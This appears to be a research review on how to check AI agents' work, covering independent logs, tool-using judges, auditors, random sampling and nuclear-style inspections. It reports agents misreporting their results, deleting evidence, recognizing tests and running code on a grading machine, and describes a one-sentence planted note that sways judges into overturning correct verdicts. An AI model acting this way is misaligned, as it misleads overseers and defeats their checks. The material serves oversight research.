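Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Keeping a log doesn't satisfy Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use.

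None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

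An agent that repairs a booking site would probably not count as high-risk, and Kainan and Hershman note that the rules don't automatically cover the tools used to build another product. Where the rules do apply, Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore meet the requirement to record events with a log written entirely by its own harness.

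Technical standards may fill some of this gap, but several are still drafts. One draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, the draft's minimum list of fields leaves out details such as an email's recipient, which an auditor would need to decide whether a person had approved the email.

### The costs of a second record

Recording takes little storage and adds little delay. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues needed a ledger only 1.08 times the size of the harness's logs, and most of it was a copy of those logs. They actually stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs. A model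 usually takes far longer than that to reply.

Upkeep may take more work. The comparison needs a separate rule of about 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format, and a developer may have to revise a rule whenever the harness changes how it writes its log.

Privacy is a harder problem. A ledger of everything the agent sends to the model could include the names and appointments of the booking site's customers. Brömme notes that recording more makes it easier to reconstruct events but creates problems with privacy, retention and deletion. A customer's data is hard to delete from a log that nobody can alter.

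Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. To establish whether the reminder tests ran and passed, the ledger would need the command, time, code version and exit code, but no customer data. Kainan and Hershman suggest that a company could delete a log and keep the signed statement about it. An auditor would still know the session took place, but could no longer check the statement against the log.

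Finally, the second record depends on whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues prevent the harness from changing the ledger, but the operator who controls the database still could. Outside timestamps would reveal whether entries were rewritten later, but not whether the operator left some out from the start.

The model's provider may keep its own copy of each call, which can serve as a further check. For the GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. A provider also sees only the traffic with the model, so it can't confirm an exit code. And if the same company supplies both the model and the harness, as OpenAI does with Codex, the provider's copy isn't independent of the company that wrote the logging software.

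An operator who wants outsiders to trust the ledger therefore needs another party to run it or hold a copy. That party would need to see records the operator may want to keep private and have no stake in what they contain.

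## Monitors that collect their own evidence

A record kept outside the harness can show that the booking agent never ran the reminder tests, but not whether the reminders work. The monitor has to examine the program to find out. An agentic judge is a model that evaluates an agent's work and has tools to inspect the result directly, for example by running tests, opening files or querying a database. It can check things the agent skipped, but it can also check too early, or find the right evidence and misjudge it.

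### From a task to a verdict

Two agentic judges from October 2026 share the name VeriCUA (CUA stands for computer-using agent). One is the system by Wang and colleagues, whose judge learned to search for a single slide without notes. The other comes from Google and the University of Hong Kong and appears in *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). On the booking site, a judge built like Google's would work as follows:

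1. It looks around to learn which files, folders and databases exist.
2. It turns the developer's request into requirements that it can check, such as "appointments after the clock change show the right time".
3. It picks a check for a requirement that is still open, such as running a test or reading a stored email.
4. Its harness records which tool ran, what came back and what kind of source that was. The harness rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.
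5. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and returns to step 3 until it has settled them all or used up its budget.
6. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict of success or failure, or into an abstention.

The developer's request doesn't mention reminders, so the judge would probably test them only if it came across the reminder code in step 1.

Google's VeriCUA also separates what the judge observed from what the agent said. A file's contents after the run count as "attested" evidence. The agent's closing message is only "asserted", and so is a screenshot taken before the action whose effect is being checked. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement is met. The system can mark a requirement as unmet only if separate checks produce evidence that it wasn't met.

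The judge may still misread what it finds. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that therefore checks the judge's claims. The judge, here an investigating model, must cite the exact passage that supports each claim. A separate verifier retrieves the cited passage and compares exact values mechanically. If the judge claims that a lookup returned $200 and the record shows $250, the verifier rejects the claim. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the verified claims behind it.

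### Learning what to check and when to stop

A judge with tools has to decide which checks are worth running. Wang and colleagues argue that it can't learn this from the task description, because the value of a check depends on where the evidence is. In their version of VeriCUA, one model (the Judge) chooses the checks and decides when to stop, while another (the Probe) carries them out.

They compared the verdicts with the true outcomes on desktop, mobile and web tasks. Without training, Judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the true outcome 68% to 70% of the time on average. After training on desktop tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Judge reached 74%, and its checks used about half as much text as those of GPT-5.4.

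The training reward was highest for a correct verdict reached without any checks, and it penalized a wrong verdict more heavily if the Judge hadn't checked. The Judge therefore had a reason to check only when the existing evidence was too weak. Most of the improvement came on desktop tasks, where agreement rose from 74% to 82%. On web tasks, agreement rose only from 61.5% to 62.75%, so the trained Judge was still wrong there more than a third of the time.

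### What independent collection adds

The clearest benefit of having a judge collect its own evidence is that it accepts fewer failed runs. Google's VeriCUA was compared with a model that read screenshots and with a checking program that a model wrote for each task. AndroidWorld consists of phone tasks and OSWorld of desktop tasks.

| Judge | AndroidWorld: correct verdicts | AndroidWorld: failed runs accepted | OSWorld: correct verdicts | OSWorld: failed runs accepted |
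|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads screenshots | 78.4% | 15.4% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| Runs one generated program | 82.4% | 16.9% | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| Google's VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 79.5% | 13.9% |

These figures count an abstention as a verdict of failure, which lowers the number of failed runs accepted but also rejects some good ones.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 long jobs by a personal-assistant agent. People had already made 2,586 judgments about these jobs, each on whether the agent met a specific criterion. Of these, 2,175 concerned the outcome, such as whether a saved report contained the right total. The other 411 concerned the process, such as whether the agent consulted a certain account before reporting the total. The scores below are F1 for finding unmet criteria, and every judge ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

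| Judge | What it can inspect besides the agent's answer | All criteria | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Sauron's lead over Gandalf, another agentic judge, is larger on process than on outcome, as expected, since only Sauron can read the trajectory. Gandalf still does well on process because some actions leave evidence in the final state, and a judge can sometimes guess from the agent's answer what the agent did.

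That guess fails when the answer is wrong. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 other runs, including invented claims and actions that silently had no effect, and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf caught 52% and flagged 43%, so its flags were weak evidence of a fault. With the full trajectory, Gandalf caught 74% and flagged 7%. But for faults where the agent's claims contradicted the final state, it still flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, so giving a judge both sources does not ensure that it compares them.

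When the researchers removed parts of Sauron, its F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the trajectory and by 0.03 without the verification of claims. Most of the benefit therefore came from what Sauron could inspect.

Sauron disagreed with the human judgments in 65 cases. In 48 of them it applied the criterion more strictly, and in only three did it disagree about what the evidence showed. But Sauron was given its criteria, so on the booking site it would check the reminders only if somebody had listed them. It was also much weaker at finding errors that nobody had planted. On 31 recorded software runs with annotated errors, it identified both the place and the type of only 10% of the errors.

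A judge's findings can also help the agent correct its work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding models a separate critic that started in a fresh context, ran its own checks and returned its findings so the agent could fix its work. In two of the four designs, the critic also received the agent's trajectory. Depending on the design, the review raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, and added at most 25% to the cost. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to check again raised the share solved by 2.1 to 6.2 points, but increased the cost by 48% to 76%.

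### Reading the trajectory, the state or both

A judge that inspects the final state could ignore the trajectory, use it as a guide, or leave it to another judge. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares these options for detecting harm by agents. Its three judges used the same model and definition of harm. One read the trajectory and the agent's final message, one had read-only tools for inspecting the state the agent left behind, and one had both.

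The judges limited to one source both gave verdicts on 127 harmful runs:

| Which judge caught the harm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| State judge only | 33 |
| Trajectory judge only | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

The trajectory judge missed harms that looked like routine work in the record. In one case, an agent replaced a user's stored payment card with a decoy, but the trajectory recorded only that the agent had written a card. The state judge missed cases where an agent complied with a harmful instruction but left no trace in the state. It also missed a deletion, because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed.

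Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it catches 86% of the harms, compared with 78% for the state judge alone and 60% for the trajectory judge alone. It also raises more false alarms, with 15 on 86 harmless runs, compared with 14 for the state judge and 6 for the trajectory judge.

The judge with both sources caught 69% of harms on the largest benchmark, compared with 77% for the combined rule. On the other two benchmarks, the difference was only one or two runs. The difference in tool use was much clearer. After reading an account of what happened, the judge with both sources made about half as many tool calls as the state judge, averaging 12.6 per run compared with 24.1 over the same 150 runs.

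However, the judge with both sources did no worse overall than the state judge, even though it made fewer checks. On the largest benchmark, the state judge caught only 64% of harms. In a partial repeat with GPT-4.1, the judge with both sources missed 7 of 31 harms and the state judge missed 12 of 30. The trajectory evidently made up for some of the missing checks. These results favor giving the trajectory to a second judge over hiding it from everyone.

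The trajectory also contains wording that can affect a judge. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's harmful command and its result identical and changed only how the task described them. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the task asked for a compliance report, and 1 of 6 when the task also presented the action as authorized. The state judge caught all 6 in both cases. With so few runs, the trajectory judge's drop could be chance.

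### Finding evidence without understanding it

A monitor on the booking site might open the reminder code, read the line that subtracts an hour, and not realize that the agent's fix has made that line a bug. AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun, Yan and colleagues, tests whether monitors can both find the relevant evidence and understand what it means. A monitor has to name decisions that a user should verify and point to the evidence for them.

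In one part, the researchers changed five documented behaviors in each program so that all the existing tests still passed. For example, a program that should count only exact answers as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning. A judge that only reran the tests would find nothing wrong. Another part uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to a decision, and the monitor has to identify that decision.

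On the real sessions, all eight models scored higher for finding the evidence than for identifying the decision. Kimi K3 scored 0.55 for evidence and 0.42 for the decision. When the researchers then grouped related actions in the record and linked each to its source, every model's evidence score rose, but one model's decision score fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.508. The gap between the two scores proves little by itself because they measure different things. But a monitor that cites the right lines may still have misunderstood them, so developers shouldn't treat accurate citations as proof that its verdict is correct.

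### One false note in the judge's brief

A judge can also understand the evidence and still decide against it. Judges often receive a comment from an earlier reviewer or a cheaper model along with their task. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when that comment is wrong.

The researchers gave four judges the full trajectories of agents' runs, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first evaluated a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence that contradicted this verdict without giving reasons, and repeated the three evaluations. If the judge had accepted the run, the sentence claimed that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had rejected it, the sentence claimed that the expert had found them all met.

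The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Every judge reversed some correct verdicts on all five datasets. A milder note, from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run, still led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and accepted the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and rejected the work anyway: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

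A panel of three models compared the judges' behavior with and without the note and sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as with the customer records.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented a reason. One confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then decided that the agent had worked in the wrong copy of the directory.
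- **Under-investigation:** the judge stopped early. An agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and noticed. When the note called the work complete, it never counted them.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. The reversals by two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were spread across all three kinds. The Claude judges' verdicts changed somewhat more often in evaluations with more steps. Hard cases may also take more steps, so this doesn't establish that the extra steps caused the reversals.

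The note's effect depended on its wording and position. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and attributing the note to a domain expert had more effect than attributing it to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than unrelated text of the same length. The note had about half as much effect in the middle of the trajectory as in the judge's instructions, so whoever writes those instructions can sway the judge more easily than someone who can only add text to the trajectory.

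Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong, and it sometimes led to a corrected verdict. The table therefore counts reversals from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
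| A demand to cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that overturns rejections without a specific fault | 16% | 29% |

The one-sentence warning prevents the most damage, saving 13 percentage points of correct verdicts, but it also removes more than half of the corrections, a loss of 18 points. It is therefore worth adding if the judge is right in more than 58% (18 ÷ 31) of the cases where it disagrees with the note. The researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against, so the warning may work less well against other misleading cues.

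### When the agent has altered the final state

Even a judge that resists misleading notes depends on the state the agent left behind. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder with a planted file. Ordinary work could trigger the file's untrusted code, which left a harmless marker on the disk. A recorder outside the agent's environment logged every change to the files.

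The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of these, the agent's final report didn't mention the problem. Three of the other 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the outside log showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. The agents also deleted the marker in six trials and overwrote it in four.

A judge that read only the reports would therefore have been uninformed or misinformed in 52 of the 62 trials. A judge that looked only for the original marker at the end would have missed 10. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, so a judge that checked only whether a file existed there would have raised a false alarm.

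The agents may have made these changes without trying to hide anything. One overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. But the final state, like the agent's report, is partly the agent's work, so a judge that evaluates it afterwards needs a history of the changes from a recorder that the agent can't alter.

### When the check comes at the wrong moment

On the booking site, the remaining fault affects only appointments after the clocks change. If a judge in midwinter tests a reminder for the following week, it will see the right time.

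*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version of this problem. In the benchmark, agents have an hour to repair broken online services. In one stress test, an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, because it had tried writing to the database and happened to succeed just before the fault returned. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and correctly reported doing so.

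The benchmark's own checks rejected all 11 false reports. The checks measure a service for three minutes under continuing traffic, and they restart it or trigger the fault again. A broken service that works half the time will pass a single test half the time, but it will pass all of ten tests run at independent random moments only about once in a thousand tries.

Bad timing also occurs outside artificial cases. In 782 of the benchmark's 3,000 main trials, the repair held when the agent declared the work finished but failed after a restart or the next time the trigger occurred. A check can also miss a good repair if it runs while a backlog is still clearing. A judge therefore has to consider both when and where a fault would show.

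### When the thing measured behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests designed by regulators because the cars' software could recognize the tests. In American laboratories, a car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls in full only during the test.

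Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They reported in 2014 that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, although they had met the limit in the laboratory. After further tests by California's regulator, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software that lowered emissions during laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

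More laboratory tests would have produced more passes, even with honest technicians and perfect records. The road measurements revealed the problem because the cars could not detect that they were being tested.

Software can treat a test differently from other inputs without an elaborate plan. In Ghosh's experiment, coding agents wrote such programs when they added special cases to satisfy faulty tests. Agents themselves may also recognize a test. In the workspace study, an agent described the task in its notes as a benchmark for resisting a trap. Fu and colleagues tried to write instructions without cues that the task was a test. On the booking site, the judge could run the tests that the agent has read, and also make an ordinary booking through the public page and wait for the email.

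### Precautions and the evidence for them

These problems suggest several design choices. Researchers already use most of them, but have compared only a few with the alternatives.

| Precaution | What it prevents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh environment for each judge | One judge's actions affecting the next judge's evidence | Wang and colleagues used it but did not test its effect |
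| Read-only tools | The judge changing or repairing the work | Setia and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues restricted their judges, without a comparison |
| Snapshots from before and after the run | Confusing a deletion with a file that never existed | Sanayei and colleagues tested a judge that used them, with mixed results |
| Forming a view before reading the agent's account | The account steering the investigation | Zhang and colleagues tested a related design, with mixed results |
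| Permission to abstain | Guessing when the evidence is weak | Google's VeriCUA and Setia and colleagues measured a benefit |

Checking can damage what the judge needs to inspect. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed part of a working deployment, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions. A judge that works through the screen can't be strictly read-only, because clicking and scrolling change the program's state.

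A separate copy avoids this, but it may not match the original. Wang and colleagues made copies by repeating the agent's actions from the start, and kept only runs whose outcome was the same in six repetitions, so their results provide little evidence about runs with less stable outcomes. A frozen snapshot doesn't require repeating the agent's actions, but a monitor can't use it to check whether a service survives a restart or continuing traffic.

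Snapshots also reveal only some kinds of fault. Sanayei and colleagues tested Archipelago, a judge that compares the environment before and after the run. It caught every planted case in which an action silently had no effect, with no false alarms. Across all kinds of planted fault, though, it caught 58% and flagged 50% of clean runs.

The judge and its equipment also need protection from the agent. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 used a flaw in the set-up to run its own code on a machine that graded the work. Fu and colleagues also require that, on every task, a known repair passes their checks and doing nothing fails them.

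There is only indirect evidence for having a monitor form its own view before it reads the agent's account. Zhang and colleagues compared critics that worked only from the task's requirements with critics that also examined the agent's assumptions and claims. The first group did better by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in three of four comparisons and worse by 2.2 points in the fourth, and differences this small could be due to chance. These critics also didn't have to commit to a verdict before reading the agent's account. A stricter design, which none of these studies tested, would have the judge record its own verdict, then show it the account and any earlier reviews, and require new evidence for any change. This might prevent deference while keeping the corrections that come from better investigation, which Brown and colleagues estimate are about a third of helpful corrections.

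Abstention has better support. Google's VeriCUA gave a verdict on 82% of the AndroidWorld runs, and about 95% of those verdicts were correct. On OSWorld it gave a verdict on 78%, and about 89% were correct. Setia and colleagues tried abstaining when the trajectory judge and the state judge disagreed. On their largest benchmark, this reduced the error rate from 20% to 15%, and 84% of cases received a verdict.

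Sauron counts any criterion it can't settle as unmet. Google's figures imply that about 70% of the undecided AndroidWorld runs had failed, but only about half of the undecided OSWorld runs, so on tasks like OSWorld's this rule would reject much sound work. The alternative is to pass undecided cases to someone who can gather more evidence than the judge could.

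## Auditors: who chooses them, who pays them and who picks the sample

When a monitor can't settle a case, it can pass the case to an outside auditor, who has more time and a stronger right to ask questions. But the auditor usually starts from material that the audited company prepared, and so has the same problem as the monitor on a larger scale. Accountants, pollution regulators and nuclear inspectors have all faced this problem, and some of their remedies also apply to AI agents and the companies that build them.

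### How financial auditors compare evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Paragraph .08 of its audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, makes four general comparisons, each with a counterpart on the booking site.

| More reliable | Less reliable | On the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company | Evidence only from inside it | The email provider's copy of a reminder, compared with the agent's log |
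| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | A log that the agent can't edit, compared with one that it can |
| Evidence that the auditor obtains directly | Evidence that reaches the auditor indirectly | Reminder tests that the monitor runs, compared with output that the agent passes on |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | The full test output, compared with a line pasted into the report |

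Other paragraphs rule out concluding that a control works only from asking a company's staff, or using more evidence of the same kind to make up for poor quality. By these rules, a monitor gains little by asking the booking agent three times whether the tests passed.

The newer paragraph .10A covers information that a company received from outside and passes on to the auditor electronically, such as a shipping document or a purchase order. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either the information, to find out whether the company modified it, or the company's controls over it. According to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the rule applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor may skip the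 separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable.

The web page that the booking agent fetched is evidence of this kind. A monitor following .10A would find out how the harness stored the page, then fetch the page again and compare the two copies. This would reveal an altered copy, but not that the agent had ignored four other pages that disagreed with the one it fetched.

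The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forged documents. It relies more on how a document reaches the auditor. For instance, information from an outside party counts as a confirmation only if that party writes directly to the auditor.

### Confirmations that came through the client

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because €1.9 billion in its accounts, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. The company had reported that trustees were holding the money in Asian bank accounts.

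Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018, EY did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the company's cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Wirecard later said the money was at two banks in the Philippines. When the auditors pressed for confirmation in 2020, both banks replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Within days the company filed for insolvency. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

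A bank letter is strong evidence only if it is much more likely to arrive when the money exists than when it doesn't. If the letter passes through the client, or through a trustee whom the client chose, a dishonest client can supply it whether or not the money exists. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and collecting more such letters doesn't raise it. The auditor can raise it by writing directly to the bank at an address the auditor found independently. The agent that uploaded its own data to a public site and then cited the site created the same kind of false outside source, whatever its reasons.

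### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Direct access to evidence does little good if the auditor would rather not find anything. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

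The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But control plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

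The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
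- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

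The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported their emissions accurately.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found more honest reporting at the plants that hadn't hired the firm, so better auditors don't explain the result.

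The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. Testing every combination would have required sixteen groups of about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe if no one repeated the readings. Plants free to choose their auditor would still look for a lenient one, even with repeat readings. An auditor assigned at random but without a fixed fee might be unable to afford the measurements. The researchers also have some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

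An AI agent or developer that picks the model reviewing its work is like a plant that hires its own auditor. A developer that tries several monitors and keeps the one that flags the fewest problems is selecting for leniency, even if it only wanted fewer false alarms.

### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose an agent has taken 200 actions, 10 of them bad, and an auditor has time to check 20. If the auditor picks at random, the first check misses the bad actions with probability 190/200. If it does, 199 actions remain, of which 189 are fine, so the second misses with probability 189/199. The chance that all 20 checks miss is:

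190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 = 0.34

The auditor therefore finds at least one bad action 66% of the time. For N actions, d of them bad, and n checks, the formula is:

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad items.

A simple formula approximates the number of checks needed. If an auditor checks n of N actions at random, each bad action escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the escapes were independent, all d bad actions would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing every bad action that the auditor will accept, gives n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)). For 200 actions, 10 of them bad, and β = 5%, the formula gives about 52 checks, while the exact answer is 51.

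| Bad actions among 200 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 2 | 19% | 155 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

Random checks find common faults efficiently but are likely to miss a single disastrous one. An auditor can therefore check every action that could do serious harm, such as deleting data or making a payment, and sample the rest. *AS 1105* allows the same approach for unusually large or suspicious items, but warns that results from items picked this way can't be reliably generalized to the others.

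If the agent picks the 20 actions, the auditor has no guaranteed chance of finding a bad one, because the agent can fill the sample from its 190 harmless ones. It would have to reveal a bad action only if the auditor asked for more than 190. An honest agent might well include some of its mistakes, but the auditor can't calculate how likely that is without knowing how the agent chose.

The 66% also depends on conditions that the formula leaves out. The agent must not be able to predict the sample, so the auditor should draw it after the work is finished. The check must recognize a bad action when the sample includes one. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of finding one falls from 66% to 57%. The list of 200 must also be complete, and a signature on the list can't establish that.

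### When the chance of a check is enough

Checks can also prevent bad actions that they would rarely find. Suppose the agent gains b from each bad action, keeps the gain even if caught, and pays a penalty f for each bad action the auditor finds. A random sample includes any given action with probability n/N, so the expected penalty is f × n/N. A bad action doesn't pay if:

f > b × N/n

With 20 checks among 200 actions, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Doubling the number of checks halves the required penalty.

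A flat penalty for being caught works less well, because as bad actions add up, the chance of being caught levels off while the gains keep growing. A flat penalty of 12b would deter one bad action, since the expected penalty of 1.2b exceeds the gain of b. But ten bad actions gain 10b, and a 66% chance of a 12b penalty gives an expected penalty of only 7.9b, so an agent that had decided to cheat would do better by cheating ten times.

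All this assumes that whoever is being checked knows about the checks and cares about the penalty. That is reasonable for an audit firm that could lose a third of its fee. It is less clear what caring about a penalty means for an AI agent, which pays no fines. The nearest equivalent to a fine is a low score during training, for example from a grader that runs the reminder tests on a random tenth of attempts.

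### How nuclear inspectors use declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to confirm that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Its inspectors use what the operator tells them, but in an order that makes false statements risky:

1. The operator declares every item and how much nuclear material it contains.
2. The inspectors check that the books are consistent and count the items.
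3. They choose items at random and measure them with their own methods.
4. They compare each measurement with the declared amount.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. If a store has 200 containers, each declared to hold 0.8 kilograms, an operator would have to empty ten of them to take that much. The inspectors then face the same problem as in the previous example, and need to test 51 containers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one.

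The operator could instead remove 5% from every container, which also adds up to 8 kilograms and leaves none empty. To catch this, inspectors measure some containers precisely and project the result to the whole store:

estimated shortfall = N × average of (declared amount − measured amount)

If 20 random containers average 0.04 kilograms less than declared, the estimated shortfall across all 200 is 200 × 0.04, or 8 kilograms. If measurement errors make a single comparison vary by 0.05 kilograms, the standard error of the total is about 2.2 kilograms, so a shortfall of 8 kilograms would be clearly detectable.

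The declaration is useful even though an interested party wrote it. The operator commits to a figure for every item before anyone knows which items the inspectors will open, so measuring a random sample tests all the figures at once. A monitor could treat an agent's report the same way. If an agent declares 200 passed checks and the monitor reruns 20 at random, two failures would suggest that about 20 of the 200 claims are false. Without a declaration, the monitor would learn only that two checks failed.

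### What one AI evaluator could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In these reviews, METR is unusually open about what it received, what it had to ask for and what it couldn't publish.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny and then asked for more detail on five points.

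Anthropic initially said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep signs of bad intent out of the text that monitors read. After METR requested details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also received an explanation of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, but couldn't verify the figures directly.

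METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers. An interview with one randomly chosen employee would probably miss a problem that only one in ten knew about.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

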